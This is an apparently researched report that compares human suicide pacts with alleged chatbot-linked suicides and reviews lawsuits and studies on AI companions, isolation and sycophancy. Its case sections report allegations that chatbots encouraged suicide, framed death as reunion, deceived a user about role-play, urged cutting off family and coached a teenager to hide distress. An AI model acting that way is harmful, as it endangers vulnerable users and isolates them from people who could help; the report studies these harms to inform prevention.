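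A pact can involve the same arrangement of a leader, a follower and very little outside contact. But people can agree to die without being deluded. Doctors who examined the Italian woman after the attempt found her thinking normal in form and content. She had consented because she was afraid of losing her partner, and her fear was realistic because he was suicidal.

*Suicide Pact in a Setting of Folie à Deux* (Salih, 1981) describes a case in which a suicide pact and a shared delusion occurred together. The delusion weakened with social help and a job, while the pair stayed in contact. The job may have exposed them to the views of colleagues and other people without anyone having to separate them. The improvement could also have had another cause, because delusions sometimes fade with time or treatment. Still, the case shows that a shared delusion can weaken without separation, which is useful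 to know when the two people fear separation more than anything else.

### Lovers and romantic framing

A partner, a newspaper or a court can frame death romantically whether or not the pair are lovers. Hemphill and Thornley insisted that the relationships they described did not depend on sex or love. The two boys were not lovers, and apparently neither were the two women in the hospital.

In the Nepali case, the husband proposed the pact. He asked his wife whether she loved him, told her that family and society were against them, and presented dying together as a way to preserve their love. This made the proposal a test of loyalty, which is harder to refuse than a plain suggestion. But when a relative happened to phone shortly afterward, she felt hopeful about living and told the relative everything. One of the Italian partners also described their attempt in loving terms, but only afterward,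 so this may have been a justification that played no part in the decision.

Fredrickson (2023), in *'No future to look forward to', Suicide Pacts, Intimacy and Society*, describes the suicide pact as a short-lived public problem in Britain after the First World War, when cases of young couples came before the English criminal courts and fascinated newspaper readers. People used these cases to argue about the pace of modern life and about how much freedom individuals should have in love when family and community disapproved. In Naviaux and colleagues' summary, consumer culture encouraged people to imagine themselves as the heroes of their own love stories, and the pacts arose when that ideal failed. This explains the public's fascination better than it explains the pacts themselves, because many young people must have absorbed the same stories and been disappointed in love without becoming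 suicidal.

Sympathy for a love story can also lead people to overlook violence. Fredrickson (2024) argues in *Crimes of passion and the making of modern intimate life* that public and official sympathy for people who killed out of jealousy or thwarted love helped normalize violence committed almost exclusively by men. A coroner who feels the same sympathy for two dead lovers may assume too quickly that both agreed to die.

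Japan is the usual example of a culture in which pacts had an accepted romantic meaning. *Love-Pact Suicide* (Ohara and Reynolds, 1970) discusses modern cases. Japanese scholars had traced the practice to particular norms and values, which Ohara and Reynolds thought also helped explain the public's interest in literature about it. They reported 474 incidents between 1946 and 1960, and put love pacts at 3.6 percent of Japanese suicides in that period. These figures can't both describe the whole country, because 474 incidents with two deaths each would be 3.6 percent of about 26,000 suicides, and Japan recorded nearly that many in a single year in the 1950s. The count may come from a smaller sample, and the percentage isn't safe to compare with Western figures.

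A Japanese case from the 1930s shows that whether the public saw a suicide pact as romantic depended on the kind of couple. Alpennia's *LHMP #308 Robertson 1999 Dying to Tell*, a blog summary of an article by the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, describes two women, also lovers, who survived a joint attempt. Commentators mocked them, although popular culture at the time approved of pacts between men and women who could not marry. One of the women later published an account that recast her part as only looking after a friend.

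News organizations still favor the story of lovers whom society opposes. *Portrayals of suicide and suicide attempts among LGBTQ+ individuals*, a study of Indian digital news, found that joint suicides made up 41 percent of the reports it analyzed, and attributes this to a preference for rare events that fit this familiar story. People who know pacts mainly from the news will therefore think they are more common and more romantic than they are. Of the four proposed risk factors, romantic framing has the least evidence as a cause. It is well documented in the stories others tell about pacts and, in a few cases, as a means of persuasion, but no one has tested whether it raises a couple's risk.

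### What interrupts a pact

Hemphill and Thornley believed that a pair who had decided to die had to go through with it, and one of their own cases seems to support this. A couple facing large debts and probable prosecution tried to persuade their 17-year-old son to join them. He refused and told the police, and both parents reached a hospital alive, but they declined further help and died by suicide three days later. In two other cases, one partner turned back after the attempt had begun. When her husband's uncle phoned, the Nepali wife told him what had happened, and he came to their aid. The Italian woman had already begun to reject the idea when she asked her neighbors for help. In all three cases someone outside the pact learned of it in time to get help, and in the Nepali and Italian cases that was because one partner wanted to live. Researchers hear about interruptions mainly when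 they work, so these cases can't show how often interruptions work. The two women's changes of mind show that consent to a pact can be shallow and can change within hours.

What happened after a rescue varied, and four outcomes are worth setting side by side.

| Who | Did the pair stay in contact? | Outside ties afterward | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, the younger boy | No | Family drew him back in | Settled |
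| P, the older boy | No | Few, and continued conflict at home | More attempts; alive and in treatment |
| The couple in debt | Yes | Refused all offers of help | Both died within days |
| Salih's pair | Yes | Social help and a job | Shared delusion weakened |

The two better outcomes both involved new or renewed ties to other people, whether or not the pair stayed in contact. This suggests that such ties may help, but it is far from proof. People who are already recovering accept help more easily, so the ties could be a result of recovery as well as a cause. The couple in debt also expected to go to prison, a threat no social worker could remove.

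Separating a pair can also put them in danger. P's mother was trying to end the boys' friendship when they made their pact. The two Japanese women made their attempt after their families separated them. They did better after one of them negotiated with her partner's family, which agreed to let the partner set up an independent household. The woman who negotiated went on to a successful career in film.

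Published advice reflects both concerns. Hemphill and Thornley wanted strict supervision of any two people suspected of planning to die together until someone had carefully investigated their circumstances. Naviaux and colleagues recommend disrupting the suicidal collaboration, which need not mean ending the relationship. *Suicide pacts in the mentally ill* suggests that awareness of a patient's family environment may reduce the risk, and Risal advises clinicians to consider a pact whenever a dependent couple has a problem that could part them. These recommendations come from case experience and surveys, and no one has tested them in trials. Following them would mean that when one partner is suicidal, someone also talks to the other alone. In the Italian case, someone who did this early on would have found a woman who was arguing against the plan and had nobody to help her.

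## What is known about deaths and crises involving chatbots?

Chatbot services store conversations, so after a death a family can sometimes read months of exchanges. Researchers on suicide pacts have never had such records. But the public sees only the excerpts that relatives, lawyers and journalists have chosen, and no court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths described below. If the allegations are true, the case of a Florida man attached to Google's Gemini most resembles a pact, while most of the others share only some features with pacts. Anyone who finds these accounts distressing can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.

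### The suit over Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He died by suicide in early October. His father sued Google in March 2026. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) sets out the allegations alongside police and court records.

Gavalas was going through a divorce, which the family's lawyer gives as one reason the conversations became intimate. He had also quit his job as an executive at his father's company, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Claims Google's Gemini Encouraged Delusions Before Man's Death* (2026). He called the chatbot Xia, and it wrote to him as a lover. When he asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly said no and treated the question as a psychological symptom. It allegedly told him that his father was a foreign agent, told him to cut off contact, and sent him on missions,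 including one to obtain a body for it.

Gavalas's father alleges that after the missions failed, Gemini encouraged his son to die and presented death as a way for Gavalas and the chatbot to be together. Gavalas wrote several times that he was afraid of dying, and Gemini's replies, as quoted in the complaint, reassured him about what would follow. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* also reports that Gemini eventually suggested he end his life. If the full logs confirm this, Gemini proposed the suicide to a hesitant person, much as one partner does in some human pacts.

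Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play, that Gemini had made clear it was an AI, and that it had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint alleges that there were 38 internal flags on his messages about self-harm and violence, and that Google never restricted his account or stepped in. Both accounts could be accurate, because such a long conversation could include many referrals as well as the messages the family quotes. Gemini's messages immediately after each referral would matter more than the number of referrals.

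Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems, but he had marital and legal troubles. Police arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, and he pleaded not guilty. In September he accepted an agreement that barred contact with her, but a driving offense soon put it at risk. He was due in court in October. Separations and criminal cases can precede suicides that involve no chatbot, so even complete logs would not be enough to determine how much Gemini contributed to his death.

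### Two teenagers

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the chatbot drew him into a sexualized relationship, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that he had also been struggling with his mental health.

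In messages that *The New York Times* published in 2024, the boy wrote about suicidal thoughts and the character objected. The boy then suggested that they could die together, which comes close to proposing a pact. His mother had taken away his phone a few days before he died, so he had been cut off from the character for a time.

Shortly before his death, he told the chatbot that he would come home, according to the complaint described in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025). The phrase does not mention suicide, so a program continuing a love story could easily treat it as a lover's return, but anyone who knew what he had written earlier would have had reason for alarm.

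Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. According to his parents' complaint, he brought up suicidal thoughts himself, and ChatGPT later presented itself as understanding him better than his brother did. The complaint describes ChatGPT as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. OpenAI has argued that it is not liable because he misused the chatbot. In its court answer, OpenAI also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

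A friendship can shut other people out even when it isn't romantic. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, analyzed transcripts of several such conversations using the methods of literary criticism. They argue that chatbots not only agree with users but also place the user and the chatbot in roles from a familiar story, and that each new message keeps both in those roles. In one of these stories, the chatbot is the only loyal friend of a sad, misunderstood young person, and family members appear only as people who do not understand. A close reading can show that this pattern is present in a transcript, but not how strongly it affected the user.

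### Austin Gordon

Austin Gordon died by suicide in October 2025, at age 40. He had friends, a family and, until that year, a partner, Megan Jones, whom he had met in 2022. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on an interview with Jones and on his mother's complaint against OpenAI. Jones remembers that he kept his phone face down around friends because he wanted to give them his attention.

He had used ChatGPT since early 2023, at first for silly stories and inside jokes. By late 2024, according to the complaint, he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other, and it repeatedly called itself his "digital father". When he wrote that he wanted to get back together with Jones, ChatGPT called this a bad idea for the moment. It told him he could keep talking to it whatever he did, and invited him to keep coming back. A human friend might have given the same advice about Jones, but no friend could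 have been available at every hour for months.

On Valentine's Day 2024, he told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what it would reply, and it said it appreciated him. When he told it the same thing in 2025, it said it loved him too. Cole connects the change to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024 and later acknowledged was too sycophantic. The new model may be the reason, but the later reply also drew on a much longer shared history, and the published excerpts aren't enough to separate the two causes.

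OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, so Gordon may have briefly lost the version he was used to two months before he died.

### Two cases with thinner records

The first widely reported death involving a chatbot was that of a Belgian man in 2023. Most of what is known comes from his widow, who spoke to the newspaper *La Libre* and shared parts of the conversation. He was in his thirties, had two children and had become consumed by fear about the climate. For about six weeks he confided in Eliza, a character on an app called Chai. His widow said he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if the chatbot would save humanity. In the published excerpts, Eliza presented itself as his wife's rival for his love and wrote of a shared life after death. The company behind Chai said it had since added a crisis support feature.

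The second man, a 35-year-old in Florida, fell in love with a ChatGPT persona he knew as Juliette. Press accounts from 2025 report that he had previously been diagnosed with serious mental illness and lived with his father. He came to believe that OpenAI had destroyed Juliette. On the day he died, he told ChatGPT that he was going to die and asked to speak to Juliette, and it responded with crisis resources. He died in an encounter with police. His is the clearest case in which a user believed he had lost his companion for good, though his death was not a suicide in the usual sense.

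*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulated conversations on 18 cases, and both men seem to be among them, unnamed. One entry describes anxiety that turned into delusional ideas of self-sacrifice, with a chatbot that romanticized reunion after death. Another describes a 35-year-old man whose grief over a changed service led to aggression toward family and police. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5, to label what the chatbot did and what followed in each case, so the labels summarize existing accounts and are not independent evidence of what happened.

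### Six questions about each case

For each case, the table covers the questions researchers ask about human pacts. "Alleged" marks a claim by the family or its lawyers, "log" marks published messages, and "reported" marks an account from relatives, officials or the press. "Not known" means the published accounts don't settle the question. No court has made a finding in any of these cases.

| Case | Isolated? | Did the chatbot discourage other ties? | Who first raised death? | Romantic? | Separation threatened? | Death as reunion? |
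|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Chai | Lived with wife and children (reported) | Yes, treated his wife as a rival (log) | The man (reported) | Yes (log) | Not known | Yes (log) |
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | Lived with family; withdrew (alleged) | Not known for family and friends | The boy (log) | Yes (log) | Yes, phone taken away (reported) | Possibly, "come home" (log) |
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | Lived with family (reported) | Yes (alleged) | The boy (alleged) | No | Not known | Not known |
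| Austin Gordon, ChatGPT | No (reported) | Not known | Not known | Affectionate, also parental (log) | Possibly, model replaced (reported) | Not known |
| Man attached to "Juliette", ChatGPT | Lived with father (reported) | Not known | The man (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes, believed her destroyed (reported) | Not known |
| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini | Divorcing, had left job (reported) | Yes, father (alleged) | Gemini (alleged) | Yes (log) | Apart because it had no body (alleged) | Yes (log) |

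Isolation is the feature most often associated with human pacts, but it is the hardest to find in these cases. Most of these people lived with relatives, although someone can live with family and confide only in a chatbot. The user raised death first in four of the five cases where the order is known. This does not establish who led, because a person may mention suicide hoping someone will argue against it, and the chatbot's reply could have moved the conversation either way.

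Talk of reunion appears only in cases where the relationship was romantic. But these cases became well known partly because of the romance, so the table can't show how often the two occur together.

### Cases without romance or isolation

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 article in a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes one of the chatbot's last messages, which called him a brother, praised him and described his death as an arrival. The complaint against Google quotes Gemini describing death to Gavalas in the same way. Both chatbots allegedly made death sound flattering, although Gemini was addressing a supposed lover and ChatGPT a friend. A safeguard that checked only for talk of love and reunion could miss conversations like Shamblin's.

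Mathias Habib, who was 15, fits the picture of a closed, devoted pair even less. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, describes a healthy boy at the top of his class who liked hiking, painting and making films. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that left him with a hopeless view of life. A police investigation reportedly found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the family's lawyers describes months of conversations. If the father's description is right, the contact may have been too slight to call a relationship. All of this comes from one side's press release, and OpenAI has not yet answered it in court.

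In another recent case, a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in court papers, survived because other people found out. Her family sued Google in November 2026. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, describes her as previously active and well adjusted. It alleges that Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, reports that the school's monitoring software then flagged a document she had written and alerted staff, and that her parents intervened. The family alleges that Google's own products sent no alert. The claims are unproven, but the case resembles the human pacts that ended when someone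 outside the pair learned of them in time.

In another suit, the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself alleges that ChatGPT goaded him into it. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user writes may also agree with suspicions about a relative, which puts the relative in danger as well as the user.

Sometimes a chatbot attacks a user's other relationships and no crisis follows. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife, which unsettled him. Roine and colleagues recount that the chatbot went back to its businesslike manner when he asked for help buying a rake. Roose published the transcript, which let millions of readers see the exchange. He was a reporter testing a product for two hours, so his experience doesn't show how a lonely person would react after two months.

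### Where the lawsuits stand

Garcia's case went furthest. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The companies had argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, but the judge was not persuaded at that stage that the output counts as speech. In this kind of ruling, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

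Google responded that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created or managed the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. In January 2026, both companies and Character.AI's two founders agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit before any jury could consider the logs, and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case.

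The Raine suit is now one of the California cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge coordinated in January 2026 under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. In August the trial judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), an early step, well short of a trial. Habib's lawyers expect his case to join the group.

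Google asked a judge to dismiss the Gavalas suit in May 2026. It argued that the complaint is really about what Gemini wrote, although it is framed as being about Gemini's design, and that product liability law was made for physical goods and does not fit ideas, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). No ruling has been reported on that request or in the suit that Gordon's mother filed in January 2026. Emma's case moved from state to federal court within days of its filing. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the homicide-suicide suit while the state cases go on, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. No suit has been reported over the deaths of the Belgian man and the man attached to Juliette.

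### What these cases cannot show

If the quoted messages are genuine, widely used chatbots have sometimes encouraged people who were thinking about suicide, despite training meant to prevent it. The messages can't show how often this happens or how much it raises anyone's risk.

Families and lawyers decide which deaths become lawsuits. A family is more likely to sue if it can open the dead person's account and finds something shocking there. Lawyers prefer cases in which the chatbot appears to have played a large part, with little sign of other causes. Lawsuits will therefore rarely involve deaths that followed months of bland, sympathetic replies, or crises that a chatbot helped to calm.

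The complaints also resemble one another partly because the same people wrote them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four complaints against the company in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. Eight state attorneys general sued in the same week, sharing counsel and filing complaints with long identical passages. Similar descriptions of sycophancy, humanlike manners and memory across many complaints are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be.

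The people in these suits are much younger than most people who die in pacts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces part of the plaintiffs' motion, which covers eight cases. Five involve deaths, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Their average age is 26, compared with 57 in American pacts. The difference may reflect who uses chatbots most intensely, or which deaths lawyers and reporters find most compelling.

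Research collections have the same bias. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose their six conditions based on which had documented cases. They took exactly three cases for each, so suicide and anorexia appear equally often in their collection by design. They acknowledge that these cases represent only a narrow slice of users.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. About 9 percent of American adult internet users regarded a chatbot as a friend in Elon University's survey. If chatbots had no effect, and these users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, they would still account for roughly 4,300 American suicides a year (0.09 × 48,000). This estimate is crude because it ignores age and combines figures from different years, but it is far larger than the number of lawsuits. Lawyers could easily find a few dozen deaths that followed long conversations, whether chatbot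 friendships raised the risk by half or lowered it by a third. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow users over time.

Prior illness is hard to judge from court papers, because plaintiffs have a reason to describe someone as previously healthy and companies have a reason to search for an earlier history. "No history of mental illness" may mean only that nobody had made a diagnosis, as it often does in files on human pacts. Some plaintiffs do disclose an illness. One California man who survived says he has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. An existing illness affects whether a case is evidence of risk to other users, but it does not excuse a harmful reply, since people who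 are already unwell most need safeguards to work.

Court cases could fix one of these problems, because pretrial disclosure may produce complete logs, including hotline referrals, changes of subject and ordinary days that neither side has a reason to quote. Researchers could use those logs to trace how particular conversations escalated, but they would still be studying only conversations that ended in enough harm to prompt a lawsuit.

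## Do chatbot relationships isolate people and shut others out?

AI companions seem to make some users slightly lonelier and to slightly reduce the time those users spend with other people. No study has shown that they leave users isolated, with few other ties. Researchers have barely tested for closure, in which outside views no longer reach the pair, so there is even less evidence about it.

Isolation is linked to suicide in general, not only to suicide pacts. Motillon-Toudic, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Social isolation and suicide risk*, reviewed 46 articles, most of which supported the view that isolation contributes to suicide and social support protects against it. Findings differed on whether isolation adds to the risk once researchers account for depression, since isolation and depression can each lead to the other. The articles also measured isolation in many ways. Research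 on chatbots has a similar problem because most of it measures loneliness, which is a feeling and doesn't reliably show how much contact someone has with other people.

### Lonely people and chatbots: which comes first?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it (coefficient −0.03, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to −0.01). Those who gave that reason reported lower well-being on a six-item scale that included loneliness and life satisfaction (coefficient −0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Overall, however, intensive use was associated with higher well-being (0.27), so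 time spent on the app is a poor warning sign without knowing what the person uses it for.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that people with the fewest friends gained the most from companions, as they should have if companions made up for a lack of friends. They surveyed people only once, so they can't say whether using chatbots for companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people sought companionship. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than a single survey can support.

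As in the Gallup survey of young people, loneliness could lead to chatbot use, chatbot use could lead to loneliness, or something else, such as a breakup, could cause both. Yunhao Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) by comparing Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A loss like that could explain the distress in the posts, and comparing groups can't rule it out if people never mentioned it online.

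The Gallup survey also found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Gallup's researchers say this doesn't establish whether AI supplements human relationships or replaces them, Gault reports. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship in the survey often had no trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and relationships with parents. Some of the isolation among young people therefore probably has little to do with chatbots.

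Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbot use leads to loneliness, or both. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

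The evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots isolate people. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. They describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Their definition of social use included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people do without treating a chatbot as a companion.

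Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed up with Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact. But they asked about time with people only at the follow-up, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users returned, and the most intensive users were less likely to do so. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using the chatbots, so many of these relationships end without any intervention.

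### What happens when researchers assign the chatbot?

Random assignment can establish the direction of cause and effect, but only for the factors that researchers assign. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 adults for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socializing with people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5.

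*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study (coefficient 0.03), socialized less (−0.05) and were more dependent on the chatbot (0.10). It describes these effects as small. Participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk longer. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

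The assigned conditions made little difference. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). This comparison is imperfect because the assigned topic affected how long people talked. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours each night with one character.

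Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw people in person more often. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

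This is the best evidence that AI use displaces some human contact. The effect is small, though, and participants knew which group they were in. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI, and 14 percent dropped out, while the one-day group could earn $5.71, and 26 percent dropped out. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Companion use might displace more contact because it meets the same needs as friendship, or less if the user already had nobody to call.

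*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. The longest followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal topics with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The group with the agreeable chatbot was slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but it spent no less time with other people.

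The table below puts these results side by side. The numbers come from different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Study | What researchers assigned | Loneliness or satisfaction | Contact or connection with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | Lonelier after more social use, on one question | No significant loss of connection |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | Nothing | Lower well-being with more involvement | Less time in person with more involvement (−0.14 to −0.17) |
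| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Lonelier with more use (0.03) | Less socializing with more use (−0.05) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less lonely without AI (−0.10) | More contact in person without AI (0.18) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Style of the chatbot's replies | Less satisfied after agreeable replies (0.20) | No significant difference in time (−0.03) |

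### Evidence that companions help

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session than before it, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. Loneliness also fell over the week in a control group, perhaps because people took the daily check-ins as a sign that someone cared. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a research summary published by an app company, reports that the chatbot group was still less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that in another comparison by De Freitas's team, a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger.

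SmarterArticles' blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia in which psychologists assigned nearly 300 first-year students to text a student they did not know, talk to a supportive chatbot, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The comparison may have been unfair to the chatbot, because the paired students had met briefly beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out.

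The findings of both trials can be correct. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness just after a conversation, whereas the British Columbia team compared the beginning and end of two weeks. A chatbot could relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over two weeks.

People with the least human support may also benefit least from chatbots. Moen describes a study that surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely in the next survey, but they were more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The benefit was significant only among students who already had strong support from people.

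The most important claimed benefit is suicide prevention. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3 percent, or about 30 people, said it had helped prevent their suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't know what would have happened to them without Replika, and some might have found help elsewhere. But they are describing their own lives, and their accounts deserve as much attention as those in lawsuits. The survey is biased in the opposite direction from the lawsuits because it couldn't include anyone who had died.

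### How a conversation with a chatbot is closed

Three things can shut other people out of a conversation with a chatbot. The conversation takes place on a private account, so relatives don't overhear it. The chatbot is available at any hour, so a person distressed at three in the morning doesn't have to wake a friend. And the chatbot has no friends, family or colleagues of its own who might notice that something is wrong.

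The last of these makes the pair more closed than two people would be. In a human pact, either partner can tell someone. Suppose each has a probability *p* of doing so, independently of the other. The probability that nobody outside finds out is

(1 − *p*)² for two people, and 1 − *p* for a person and a chatbot.

If each person had a 30 percent chance of telling someone, an invented figure, nobody would find out about 49 percent of human pairs and 70 percent of pairs with a chatbot. Real partners influence each other, so the true difference could be smaller. But in both the Nepali and the Italian pacts, help came because the partner who had not proposed the pact told someone. A chatbot can't do this unless the company that runs it has set up a way to alert a person.

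Private conversations, such as phone calls to a friend or entries in a diary, don't necessarily shut other people out. A chatbot is also trained on the writing of many people, so it can offer a view that nobody in the user's family holds, or suggest a doctor. And the user still lives among other people. Hemphill and Thornley's encapsulated unit replaced society for both its members, whereas a chatbot has no social life to give up and can't keep visitors away. The design of chatbots makes it possible for users to shut others out, but whether that happens depends on whether they keep confiding in people and listening to them.

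### Do users stop confiding in people?

Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether chatbots lead people to shut others out. They asked 592 people to describe a personal situation, discuss it with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, and then imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative of their choice. People who used the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). The first difference means that a randomly chosen user of the agreeable chatbot would feel more "talked out" than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the chatbots had the same effect.

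Many people have probably had this experience with a good friend, and talking a problem through once may be enough. The study also measured what people expected, so it doesn't show that anyone later kept a problem to themselves. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more or become worse at seeing that person's side. This is some evidence that such chatbots don't quickly turn users against their relatives, but the experiment didn't test the effect of months of conversation.

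Users describe other ways a chatbot relationship can shut people out. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of accounts relevant to teenagers, one user found it easier to open up because no real person was there to judge. Some felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. A woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

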